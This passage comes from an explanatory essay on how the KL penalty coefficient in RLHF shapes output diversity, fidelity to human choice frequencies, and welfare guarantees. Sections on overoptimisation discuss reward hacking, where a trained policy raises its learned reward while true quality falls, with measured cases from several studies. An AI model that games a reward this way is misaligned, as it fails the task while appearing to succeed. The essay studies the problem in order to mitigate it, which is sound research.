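KL(π, ref) = cross-entropy(π, ref) − entropy(π).

The cross-entropy is the average of −log ref(y) over the policy's responses, so it is high when the model produces text that the reference policy would rarely produce. A KL penalty with coefficient κ therefore adds κ × entropy to the objective and subtracts κ × cross-entropy. One number controls both how varied the output is and how much it resembles the reference. Soft Preference Learning, the researchers' method, gives each its own weight:

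(average fitted reward) + a × entropy(π) − b × cross-entropy(π, ref).

(The paper calls these weights α and β.) The optimum follows from the same algebra as the KL-tilted policy:

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a), or equivalently ref(y)^(b/a) × p(y)^(1/a),

where p(y) is the human choice probability. Setting a = b = κ gives the KL-tilted policy again. Raising a while holding b fixed flattens the whole distribution without changing the order of the responses. Raising b while holding a fixed gives the reference more influence and leaves the power on the human probabilities alone.

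At a = 1, the human probabilities are used unchanged, which the researchers call proportional representation. They are still multiplied by the reference term, so an exact match also requires b = 0 or a uniform reference. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a response that is a million times less probable under the reference is penalized by a factor of only about four. This weak penalty keeps the policy close to the human proportions but does little to prevent bad text.

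The method also has a DPO-style version. Slocum and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B models with b = 0.1 and various ratios of a to b. In their chat experiment, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Raising a gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's token-level sampling temperature in all nine combinations. It gave a better trade-off in six of the nine when compared with a wider set of sampling methods, including ones that cut off improbable tokens.

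The researchers also tested the models on mathematics problems, counting each as solved if any of several attempts was correct. On hard school-level problems with 128 attempts each, the standard DPO model solved 48.8 per cent. Raising the sampling temperature slightly increased this to 54.1 per cent, and Soft Preference Learning with a/b = 1.1 reached 58.3 per cent. The advantage came from trying more distinct solutions. With a single attempt, standard DPO did slightly better on the hard problems (1.4 per cent against 1.2) and clearly better on medium ones (9.0 against 5.8), where it stayed ahead even at 128 attempts. When the researchers added a cutoff for improbable tokens to both methods, the results on hard problems were mixed.

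On two sets of factual multiple-choice questions, larger values of *a* made the models' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with little change in accuracy. The models also took more varied positions when they responded 32 times to each of 60 political statements. None of these experiments compared a model's answers with how often people in a population chose each one, so only the algebra supports the claim about proportional representation.

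The best settings were well short of a = 1, the value that gives the human proportions full weight. With b = 0.1, that value requires a/b = 10, but the mathematics results came from ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. At a ratio of 1.1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy would still turn an 80 to 20 split into odds of about 300,000 to 1. At a ratio of 2, which the researchers used for their examples of varied stories, the odds would still be 1,024 to 1. The gains are evidence for allowing somewhat more variety than a KL penalty does, but only indirect evidence for matching the human proportions.

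Slocum and colleagues give two reasons for stopping early. The first is that quality falls at high ratios, although the text does not become nonsense as it does at high sampling temperatures. The second is that the labels are noisy. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the chat dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Where the disagreement is random, giving the majority extra weight removes some of the noise, as taking a vote would. A developer who accepts the second reason is no longer trying to match the spread of those labels exactly.

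### Models in place of survey respondents

Surveys allow a more direct test because they record what share of people chose each answer. Researchers use simulated respondents to try out questions and policies before paying for a human sample. Several papers from 2026 fit models to real answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure spread by how often two independent answers to the same question match. They divide the model's rate by the human rate, and a ratio of 1 means the right amount of spread. If people split 80 to 20, two random respondents agree 68 per cent of the time. Two answers from a model that always gives the majority answer match every time, so its ratio is about 1.5.

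They fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters on answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was already near 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the ratios for all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10 per cent of 1. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, the ratio for the model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

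A model can have the right amount of spread and still favour the wrong answers, since a model that splits 20 to 80 gets the same spread score as a population that splits 80 to 20. The researchers therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between answers to reproduce the human distribution. The median amount fell from between 32 and 76 per cent before training to between 6 and 11 per cent after. The improvement in spread also held when the models were compared with respondents whose answers were not used in training.

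This training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the answers people gave. The average log-probability of those answers is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, so the method needs neither an estimate of h nor a choice of κ. Skobelev and colleagues contrast it with KL-regularised preference training, where they divide the error in spread into two parts. One part comes from imperfect fitting, and more data can shrink it. The other is the difference between the KL-tilted policy and the human distribution, which can remain however much data there is. They do not estimate either part.

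Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports much less success on the World Values Survey. The study covered 12 countries and gave models a short paragraph describing each respondent, with 15 questions for training and six others for testing. After DPO training on survey answers, the most accurate model, which had 70 billion parameters, gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9 per cent of the time, up from 49.7 per cent. But the ratio of the standard deviation of its answers to that of the human answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the final ratio was 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries in the sample. The overall distance between the model's and the human distributions still shrank, because the model's average answers had become more accurate.

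Most of these tests took the model's single most probable answer. That alone can hide variety, because a model that gives an answer 51 per cent probability will produce it every time. Ziaei checked for this in the two models trained with DPO by sampling from the full distribution. The 70-billion-parameter model changed only 3.7 per cent of its answers, and its ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model itself had become too certain. Ziaei did not run this check on the model that received supervised training on the survey. Its ratio of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence against the results of Skobelev and colleagues, who read the probabilities directly and whose checks held out people rather than questions.

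Ziaei also traced the loss of spread through the general training of the 70-billion-parameter model. The ratio was 1.22 before any fine-tuning and 0.59 after supervised instruction tuning. Preference training then raised it slightly, to 0.64. Most of this model's loss of spread happened before preference training, so a different KL coefficient could not have prevented it.

A reward for individual accuracy can cause the same problem. If 60 per cent of a group answers yes, a model that always answers yes is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that answers yes 60 per cent of the time, without knowing who will say what, is right only 52 per cent of the time. To counter this, Ma, Liu and colleagues add a second reward in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026). For most questions with unordered answers, it equals the share of people in the respondent's demographic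 group who gave the model's answer, minus the share of the model's recent answers for that group that were the same. The reward is positive for answers the model gives too rarely, negative for those it gives too often, and zero when the shares match.

They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion surveys. The table shows results for new respondents on questions from the training set. Distance is zero when the model's distribution matches the human one. The last column is the correlation between the model and people in how demographic groups differ from the overall answer.

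| Method | Exact answers | Distance from human distribution | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same human average for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Model before training | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Supervised fit to human distributions | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy reward only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy and distribution rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

The second reward cut the distance by about a third without reducing accuracy. On questions the model had not seen, the distance fell by 15 per cent and accuracy was about the same. But the distance can be small even when a model ignores who holds which opinion. The first row shows that giving every respondent the same overall proportions almost eliminates it, and supervised fitting came close to doing that here. A model can match a population as a whole and still misrepresent the groups within it,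 so anyone who wants a model to match human choices has to specify whose choices. The experiment covers one model and one dataset.

Preference labels can also leave out the spread altogether. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) derives its labels from published country scores for traits such as trust and patience. The more trusting response wins every trust comparison if a country's trust score is zero or higher, and loses every one if the score is negative. After DPO training on these labels, the trust scores of the models for 16 countries had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the published scores. The study did not resolve whether the models agreed with people's actual survey answers.

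A country scoring barely above zero receives the same trust labels as one scoring far above zero. The labels therefore contain no human choice frequencies for training to reproduce, and no KL coefficient could recover them. The researchers say they use the Bradley-Terry formula as a fitting criterion, not as an estimate of human choice noise.

### Questions with a right answer

The obvious objection to matching is that it copies mistakes. If, on an arithmetic question, one labeller in five prefers the wrong answer to the right one, a model that matches the labellers will also choose the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this objection and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences.

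This answers the arithmetic case but requires the developer to sort the prompts. The experiments applied one objective to a general dataset of assistant conversations without sorting it. Many requests are also hard to classify. A question about treating back pain, for example, has some wrong answers and several reasonable ones that depend on the patient. Even on matters of taste, a labeller can misread a response or click the wrong button, and matching the spread of choices reproduces those mistakes along with real differences in preference.

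Reproducing slips is useful when the model stands in for survey respondents, because a researcher testing a questionnaire wants to find out which questions confuse people. A person asking for advice doesn't have that reason to want a random draw from other people's choices. The restaurant chain doesn't need a random draw either, since a model could report that customers split 51 to 49.

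## The view that the KL coefficient only controls how far training moves the model

A reward model is fitted to a limited set of labels and can be badly wrong about text unlike anything the labellers saw. The reference policy already writes fluent text but has not been trained on the preference labels. Many engineers regard the KL coefficient, κ, as the setting for how far to trust the reward model over the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues, for example, treat the strength of the tilt, 1/κ, as a control on how far the model drifts.

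On this view, human noise has already had its effect by the time the developer picks κ, because h is part of the fitted reward. So h gives the developer no reason to prefer κ = 1 over κ = 0.02. Noise still matters indirectly, because a limited number of careless labels leaves larger errors in the reward model, which is a reason to trust the reward less. But collecting more labels would shrink those errors without changing h.

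### The reference policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the KL penalty is more than a precaution. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They think this is wrong even if the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce a range of text. A forum post based on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough, but the trained model repeated the word as many times as possible.

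They propose to treat fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the developer wants responses with some property, such as being inoffensive, and sets the reward to the log-probability that a response has it:

r(y) = log P(property | y).

A log-probability is never above zero, so exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy serves as the prior, the probability of each response before any evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each response given that the property holds:

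P(y | property) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / P(property).

This is the KL-tilted policy at κ = 1. If the reference gives two responses equal probability, and they are inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the posterior gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A developer could sample from the posterior without training by drawing responses from the reference and keeping each one with probability exp(r(y)).

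Training makes the model itself approximate the same distribution. The posterior is the optimum of the penalised objective, and raising the objective always brings the policy closer to it. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

### Whether the Bayesian reading makes κ = 1 special

At other values of κ, the evidence is exp(r(y)/κ), which is the original probability raised to the power 1/κ. At κ = 0.5 the probability is squared, as if the response had passed two independent checks for the property. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe the penalty as setting the strength of the update, which becomes infinite without a penalty. A reader suggested in a comment on their post that ordinary training may resemble an update on a pretend dataset that contains each example 50 times. This corresponds to κ = 0.02, where 1/κ is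 50.

A coefficient of 1 therefore counts the evidence once, provided that exp(r(y)) is the probability of the event the developer cares about. Korbak and colleagues choose 1 in their derivation and note that the reward can absorb any other value. They also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

A Bradley-Terry score doesn't automatically meet the condition. Comparisons determine the score only up to a constant for each prompt, so exp(r(y)) can exceed 1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, shift the reward so that its maximum is zero, which keeps exp(r(y)) at or below 1 and leaves the policy unchanged. But exp(r(y)) is still not the probability of a particular human judgement. Suppose people prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and A is the best response available. After the shift, exp(r(y)) is 1 for A and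 0.25 for B, but the probability that B beats A is 0.2, and 0.25 is the odds.

The developer could instead condition on the event that a labeller prefers the response to a rival exactly as good as A. This event has probability 0.5 if the response is A and 0.2 if it is B. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, conditioning gives A a probability of 71 per cent, while the tilted policy at κ = 1 gives it 80 per cent. The labels are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which event the developer should condition on.

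κ = 1 is correct when the event is that a logit chooser picks the response out of a large batch of samples from the reference. A developer would need a reason to want the resulting policy. Hubinger and colleagues suggest designing the reward to fit the theory, by asking people how likely a response is to have a stated property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward.

The Bayesian reading also fails to explain why the penalty should protect against a bad reward. Hahami and colleagues consider a response whose reward is uncertain, with a normally distributed error of variance σ². Averaging over the error by Bayes' rule *raises* the effective reward by σ²/(2κ), which is 5 when σ = 1 and κ = 0.1. They get a reduction of the same size only by assuming that an adversary picks the error.

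### How developers set the coefficient

The usual coefficients for learned rewards, 0.01 to 0.1, are still in use. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, train story-writing models with a default κ of 0.02 and try values from 0.002 to 0.1. Developers often use lower values when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with 0.001, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes training on mathematics problems without the penalty. Raychev and colleagues use 0.00003 to train some of their story-judging models, whose reward depends on reaching the correct verdict.

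*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a much larger coefficient of 10 in one experiment, because 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. Differences in reward scale probably explain part of the range of coefficients.

Developers give reasons related to training. The 2025 paper lists stabilising the results, keeping the text fluent and limiting reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well) as reasons for the penalty. Developers who drop the penalty argue that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The low values for checkable answers fit the engineering view, since a program that checks answers is usually more reliable than a model of human taste.

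Some developers change κ during a run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests a schedule that divides the original coefficient by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. The schedule did notably better than a fixed coefficient, although resetting the reference policy did better still. Lowering κ this way would make little sense if it were an estimate of the labellers' noise, which stays the same while the model trains.

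### Overoptimisation

The penalty is mainly meant to limit overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the learned reward after true quality has stopped improving. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by scoring policies with a second, stronger reward model that stood in for human judgement. The two scores diverged as training went on. Hubinger and colleagues highlight another finding from the 2022 study, that at the same distance from the reference, an explicit KL penalty produced more learned reward but no more true reward. Stopping training early worked about as well, which suggests that the distance matters more than how it is limited.

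Overoptimisation still occurs with newer reward models that are themselves language models. Raychev and colleagues trained a large "gold" judge on pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on, and trained smaller judges on the gold judge's verdicts. The smaller judges then supplied the preferences used to train a four-billion-parameter story-writing model. When the judge also had four billion parameters and reasoned before each verdict, the story-writing model's Elo rating (a score based on pairwise wins) peaked at 803 according to the gold judge and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the model at its peak would beat the later version about 85 per cent of the time.

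The writer trained with a judge of the same size that gave verdicts without reasoning peaked at 961, even though the reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed set of stories. The gold judge labelled the training pairs for both judges, so differences in label noise can't explain the gap. The reasoning judge may have lost more accuracy as its writer's stories changed, but the experiment did not measure this, and the two judges were also trained by different methods. "True quality" here means quality according to the gold judge's verdicts, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs and could be wrong about machine-written stories.

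A larger κ limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" for this reason. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of coefficients on a one-billion-parameter model. Higher coefficients kept the model closer to its reference but restricted useful exploration. The highest true reward came from a different method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable and lets the model move a moderate distance from the reference.

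### Small and large coefficients without human labels

Developers have to choose κ even when no person labels anything. Suppose a program gives each response a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. At the exact optimum,

log-odds of a valid response = log-odds under the reference + 1/κ.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this formula to find the κ that makes 90 per cent of responses valid. The required κ is 0.23 if 10 per cent of the reference's responses are valid and 0.45 if half are. If the reference already reaches 90 per cent, κ is infinite, meaning no training is needed. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out that, under the same formula, no success rate can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/κ), which is about 2.7 at κ = 1.

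In theory, a small κ is harmless in this setting, because as κ approaches zero the ideal policy drops the invalid responses and keeps the valid ones in the reference's proportions. Dymetman shows how a limited model can instead collapse onto a few outputs. The experiment used all 27 three-symbol sequences of 0, 1 and 2, and counted a sequence as valid if its first and last symbols matched. The reference produced a valid sequence about 35 per cent of the time. The policy being trained could base each symbol only on the one before it, so it had no direct way to match the third symbol to the first.

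| κ | Where the trained policy put its probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 together |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 alone |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 alone |

At κ = 0.1 the ideal policy would produce valid sequences more than 99.9 per cent of the time and would still give nearly half its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The limited policy could not reproduce that spread, and it raised its rate of valid sequences by concentrating on a few of them instead. Dymetman also found that a policy able to represent the ideal one collapsed at small κ when training started from the reference. Starting from a solution for a moderate κ reduced the collapse. The example is tiny, but it shows that a policy can lack variety because of the model or the training method, with no human choices involved.

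In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested large coefficients on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it without a penalty until just before its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems began to fall. They then made that version the new reference and continued training with κ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. When training continued without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1.0, included as a stress test, kept accuracy stable but stopped it from improving.

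This experiment rewarded correct answers, so κ = 1.0 is unrelated to matching human choice frequencies, and an error-prone preference model cannot explain the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues think the model settled on solution patterns that worked on the training problems but did not generalise. The KL penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model but only weakly discourages abandoning some of the reference's good solutions. When they instead mixed correct answers from the reference into training and changed the objective to match, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent.

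### The same labellers with a worse reward model

The best κ can change while h stays fixed. For example, let h = 1 and consider three responses. A has utility 1.386 and B has utility 0, so people prefer A to B by 4 to 1. C is nonsense with utility −4, and the reference policy is a thousand times less likely to produce it than either A or B. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but its score for C may be wrong because no labeller saw anything like C. The table gives the κ that maximises the average utility of the policy's responses.

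| Learned score of C | Error | Best κ | Average utility at best κ | Average utility at κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | as small as possible | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.32 | 1.33 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.19 | −4.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.85 | 1.07 | −4.00 |

The untrained reference has an average utility of 0.69. In the second row, training at κ = 0.1 is worse than not training at all, because the policy chooses C about a third of the time. In the last two rows it chooses C almost every time. The labellers are equally noisy throughout, and only the error in one score changes. With a learned score of 5, the best κ passes 1, and nothing special happens at that point. (A change in h would rescale the fitted rewards, so it could also move the best κ.)

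A single coefficient is a crude remedy here, because raising it to suppress C also weakens the correct preference for A over B. The worst-case correction of Hahami and colleagues would lower only the uncertain score. If the developer knew that C's score had a standard error of 3, then at κ = 0.5 the correction would lower a learned score of 3 by 9, to −6. In practice, developers often estimate the uncertainty from how much several reward models disagree, but those models may all make the same mistake.

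### Whose choices the randomness represents

In the third row, the best policy produces A 11.5 times as often as B, or in 92 per cent of the cases where it produces one of the two, while the labellers prefer A by 4 to 1. The 92 per cent depends on the mistaken score of a third response that hardly anyone would choose. Supporters of preference matching can object that such a policy's random outputs look like a spread of opinion but represent no person or population.

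Defenders of the engineering view can reply that the policy was never meant to represent anyone's choices. In a comment on the forum post about Korbak's paper, one reader argues that a model should give the response that looks best given its beliefs, since "The optimal action is not random". The reader values the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. On this account, a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly.

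Another commenter disagrees and wants the trained model to be a conditioned version of the original, as in the Bayesian reading. This matters most if the developer wants a model that predicts the world well, because staying close to existing data has value in itself. The trained model's randomness would represent the reference policy's uncertainty after the update, but it still wouldn't represent how often labellers choose each response.

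The engineering reply is convincing for an assistant whose users want one good answer, but not for a model that simulates survey respondents. A κ chosen to guard against reward errors would match the spread of respondents' answers only by coincidence. A researcher would have to target that spread directly, for example by fitting the recorded answers or by giving entropy its own weight.

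## The view that both parameters should be judged by average welfare

A third view judges a training method by average welfare, the mean utility that the policy's responses give to the people concerned. On this view, reproducing people's choices and staying close to the reference policy are only means to giving them good responses. Gölz and colleagues work out what this standard implies when people want different things. They replace the KL penalty with a hard limit, τ, on how far the policy may diverge from the reference. The two are equivalent because the best policy at any κ is also the best policy within a limit equal to that policy's divergence, and every limit corresponds to some κ (possibly zero or infinite).

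In this model, people have different utilities, all between 0 and 1, but choose with the same precision, h. A method receives only the labels and returns one policy for everyone. Its performance on a given population is measured by the highest average utility that any policy within the KL limit could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy it returns. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, reference policies and KL limits, given unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case the method delivers half the welfare it could have.

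### Why noisy choices carry information

Suppose 30 per cent of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0. The other 70 per cent value A at 0.4 and B at 0.5, so they slightly prefer B. A has the higher average utility, 0.58 compared with 0.35. If everyone chose with perfect precision, A would win only 30 per cent of the labels, and the labels would not show that the minority cares far more. At h = 5, the minority picks A 99 per cent of the time, and the majority picks it by mistake 38 per cent of the time. A then wins 56 per cent of the pooled labels, so they favour the response with the higher average utility.

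People's mistakes reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another, because they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The choices of very precise choosers reveal little about the strength of their preferences, since they pick the better option almost every time whether the difference is large or small.

The labels would measure average welfare exactly if the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the utility gap, because the pooled share for A would then depend only on the average gap. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps but flattens for large ones. At h = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance of picking the better response 12 percentage points above one half, while a gap of 1 raises it by only 49 points, so strong preferences count for too little. At h = 1, the figures are 2.5 and 23 points, which is close to proportional.

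This curvature can cause a loss only when people with different utilities are pooled. If everyone has the same utilities, a fitted reward ranks the responses correctly at any h above zero.

### Bounding the curve with straight lines

Let F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the logistic curve, so that a person prefers A to B with probability F(h × [u(A) − u(B)]). For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the chord joining its values at d = 0 and d = 1:

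[F(h) − 1/2] × d ≤ F(h × d) − 1/2 ≤ (h/4) × d.

Write s = h/4 for the slope of the tangent and c = F(h) − 1/2 for the slope of the chord, which is never steeper. For negative gaps the curve is a mirror image and the two lines swap places. Since no utility is negative, one inequality covers both cases:

F(h × [u(A) − u(B)]) − 1/2 ≤ s × u(A) − c × u(B).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people who disagree. With U for average utility,

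(share of labels for A over B) − 1/2 ≤ s × U(A) − c × U(B).

If A wins at least half the labels, the left-hand side is zero or more, so U(B) is at most s/c times U(A). The factor works out as

s/c = (h/2) × (1 + exp(−h)) / (1 − exp(−h)).

At h = 5, s is 1.25 and c is 0.493, so the factor s/c is 2.53. When there are only two responses, choosing the more popular one therefore gives at least 39 per cent of the welfare that the better one would give. The factor approaches 1 as h falls to zero and is close to h/2 for precise choosers. Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1 per cent of the time, which implies a precision h of about 4.6 and a factor of 2.34.

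### A loss that no method can avoid

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below this factor when there are many possible responses. The proof constructs a population whose labels contain no useful information. At h = 5, for example, about 20 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent or so value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority choose the special response more consistently than the majority choose against it, and with the exact proportions every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. As the value the majority place on the other responses shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, with the proportions adjusted to keep the split even, the ratio rises to 2.53. No method can find the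 special response except by luck, however many labels it has.

If each person makes two or more comparisons, patterns within a person's answers might reveal the special response. The lower bound then applies only to methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other, and the usual methods are among these. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. Collecting multiple comparisons from each person could therefore reduce a loss that collecting more single comparisons would not.

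Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy to be the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the labels against any policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. By the inequality above, the highest average utility is therefore at most s/c times the equilibrium policy's. The proof works for any reference policy and any KL limit because both policies face the same restriction, and the guaranteed factor depends only on h.

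The formula assumes unlimited labels. Under that assumption, a lower h gives a smaller factor, which seems to favour careless labellers. With a limited number of labels, the guarantee for NLHF includes an error term that grows as h falls. If h drops from 5 to 0.5, keeping the main part of that error constant takes roughly 100 times as many labels.

### Reward fitting as a vote

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to the whole population. When people disagree, that reward is no longer h times anyone's utility, but it still ranks responses by how often they win against randomly drawn rivals. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the response's reward. Voting theorists call this win rate the Borda score. As Halpern and colleagues explain, ranking by Borda score favours broadly acceptable responses over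 ones that some people love and others dislike.

As κ approaches zero, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion without a KL limit is always greater than s/c and at most the square of s/c. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove an upper bound of twice s/c, which is tighter when h exceeds about 3.8. The table combines the two papers' bounds.

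| h | Best possible guarantee, achieved by NLHF | Worst case for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 10.00 |

The same range applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on language models. It trains no policy and has no κ, but the top-ranked model could still be much less useful on average than another model on the list.

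Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. Alipour and Goyal prove that this rule also has a distortion of at most twice s/c, even though it discards the margins of victory. They also show that when h is large, any rule that always picks a single response from pairwise results of limited precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625 × h. NLHF, which can randomise, guarantees a distortion of at most about 0.5 × h. It randomises to hedge against what the labels leave unknown, not to copy anyone's choices.

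Exact copying can do badly by this standard. Suppose a policy picks a person at random and gives the response that person would choose from the full list. It reproduces the population's choice frequencies, and voting theorists call it random dictatorship. Alipour and Goyal prove that when choosers are precise, its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. For example, suppose there are ten equal groups, each with its own favourite worth 1, and everyone values a shared compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0. A policy that always gives the compromise has an average utility of 0.9. With perfectly precise choosers, random dictatorship never gives it, and the average is 0.1. At h = 5, people choose the compromise often enough to raise the average to 0.39. (Xiao and colleagues define matching with a single fitted reward, which gives the same policy only if that reward describes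 the whole population's choices.)

### A KL limit that leaves only two badly ranked responses

The distortion of RLHF grows roughly in proportion to h without a KL limit, but it can grow exponentially with one. Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential growth using an example with effectively three responses. The table gives the example's values at h = 5.

| | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
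|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 93.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

C is by far the best response, and A is about three times as good as B. People who compare A and B directly choose A 69 per cent of the time. But suppose nearly every comparison involving A or B is against C. B then wins 6.9 per cent of its comparisons, mostly because of the minority, while A wins 4.8 per cent. The majority prefers A to B, but both lose to C so heavily that this preference barely affects their win rates. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, by 0.376.

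This error would be harmless if the policy could choose C. But suppose the reference gives A and B almost equal probability and C a probability of 10^−100. A limit of τ = 1 then allows any split between A and B but keeps C's probability below half a per cent. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B, while the best permitted policy puts nearly all of it on A. NLHF would also favour A, because A beats B directly.

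The exponential growth comes from changing the population as h rises. The majority's utility for A becomes 1/h, and the minority's share becomes 10/(10 + exp(h)). The average utility of A is then exp(h)/(10h) times that of B, a ratio of 3.0 at h = 5 and 220 at h = 10. The NLHF guarantee at h = 10 is 5.0. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded at any h.

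The two parameters also act differently in the original population, where h = 5. The next table keeps the labels fixed and varies κ.

| κ | What the tilted policy produces | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| no training | A and B equally often | 0.125 |
| 1 | B 59% of the time, otherwise A | 0.114 |
| 0.1 | B 98% of the time, otherwise A | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | C almost always | 0.937 |

Changing κ never corrects the ranking of A and B. It controls how strongly the policy acts on that ranking and whether C is within reach. Welfare first falls as the penalty weakens, then jumps when the policy can move far enough to reach C. (A very small κ works here only because the reward model is right about C, so there is no overoptimisation.)

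If h falls to 1 while the people's utilities and the mix of comparisons stay fixed, A wins 32 per cent of its comparisons with C and B wins 30 per cent. The fitted reward therefore ranks A above B, and RLHF favours A over B at every κ. The noisier labels give the better ranking because they now reflect the majority's mild preference for A.

When people disagree, doubling h is no longer equivalent to halving κ. Precision affects what we can learn from the labels about average welfare, including which response gets the higher score, while the KL limit determines which policies are allowed and so which errors in the scores matter.

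A developer cannot choose κ from distortion alone. The guarantee for NLHF with a KL penalty compares its policy only with policies that are no further from the reference, so a method that returned the reference unchanged would score perfectly. A developer still has to weigh the welfare that a looser limit might allow against the risk of relying on a bad reward.

### Comparisons drawn from the reference policy

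The three-response example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference, because labellers mostly see C while the reference almost never produces it. If the comparisons came from the reference, nearly all of them would be between A and B, and the fitted reward would rank A first. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF could do in that case.

A 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues largely answers the question. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) summarise its main result in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the reference, and the developer cuts off extreme fitted rewards before training the policy, the distortion of RLHF grows at most linearly with h. NLHF has the same rate, though the constant for RLHF may be larger. The result suggests that the exponential losses come from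 a poor choice of comparisons or from extreme rewards, and that a KL limit alone does not cause them. Because the result assumes the cutoff, it does not establish the same bound for ordinary RLHF.

### Worst cases and measured losses
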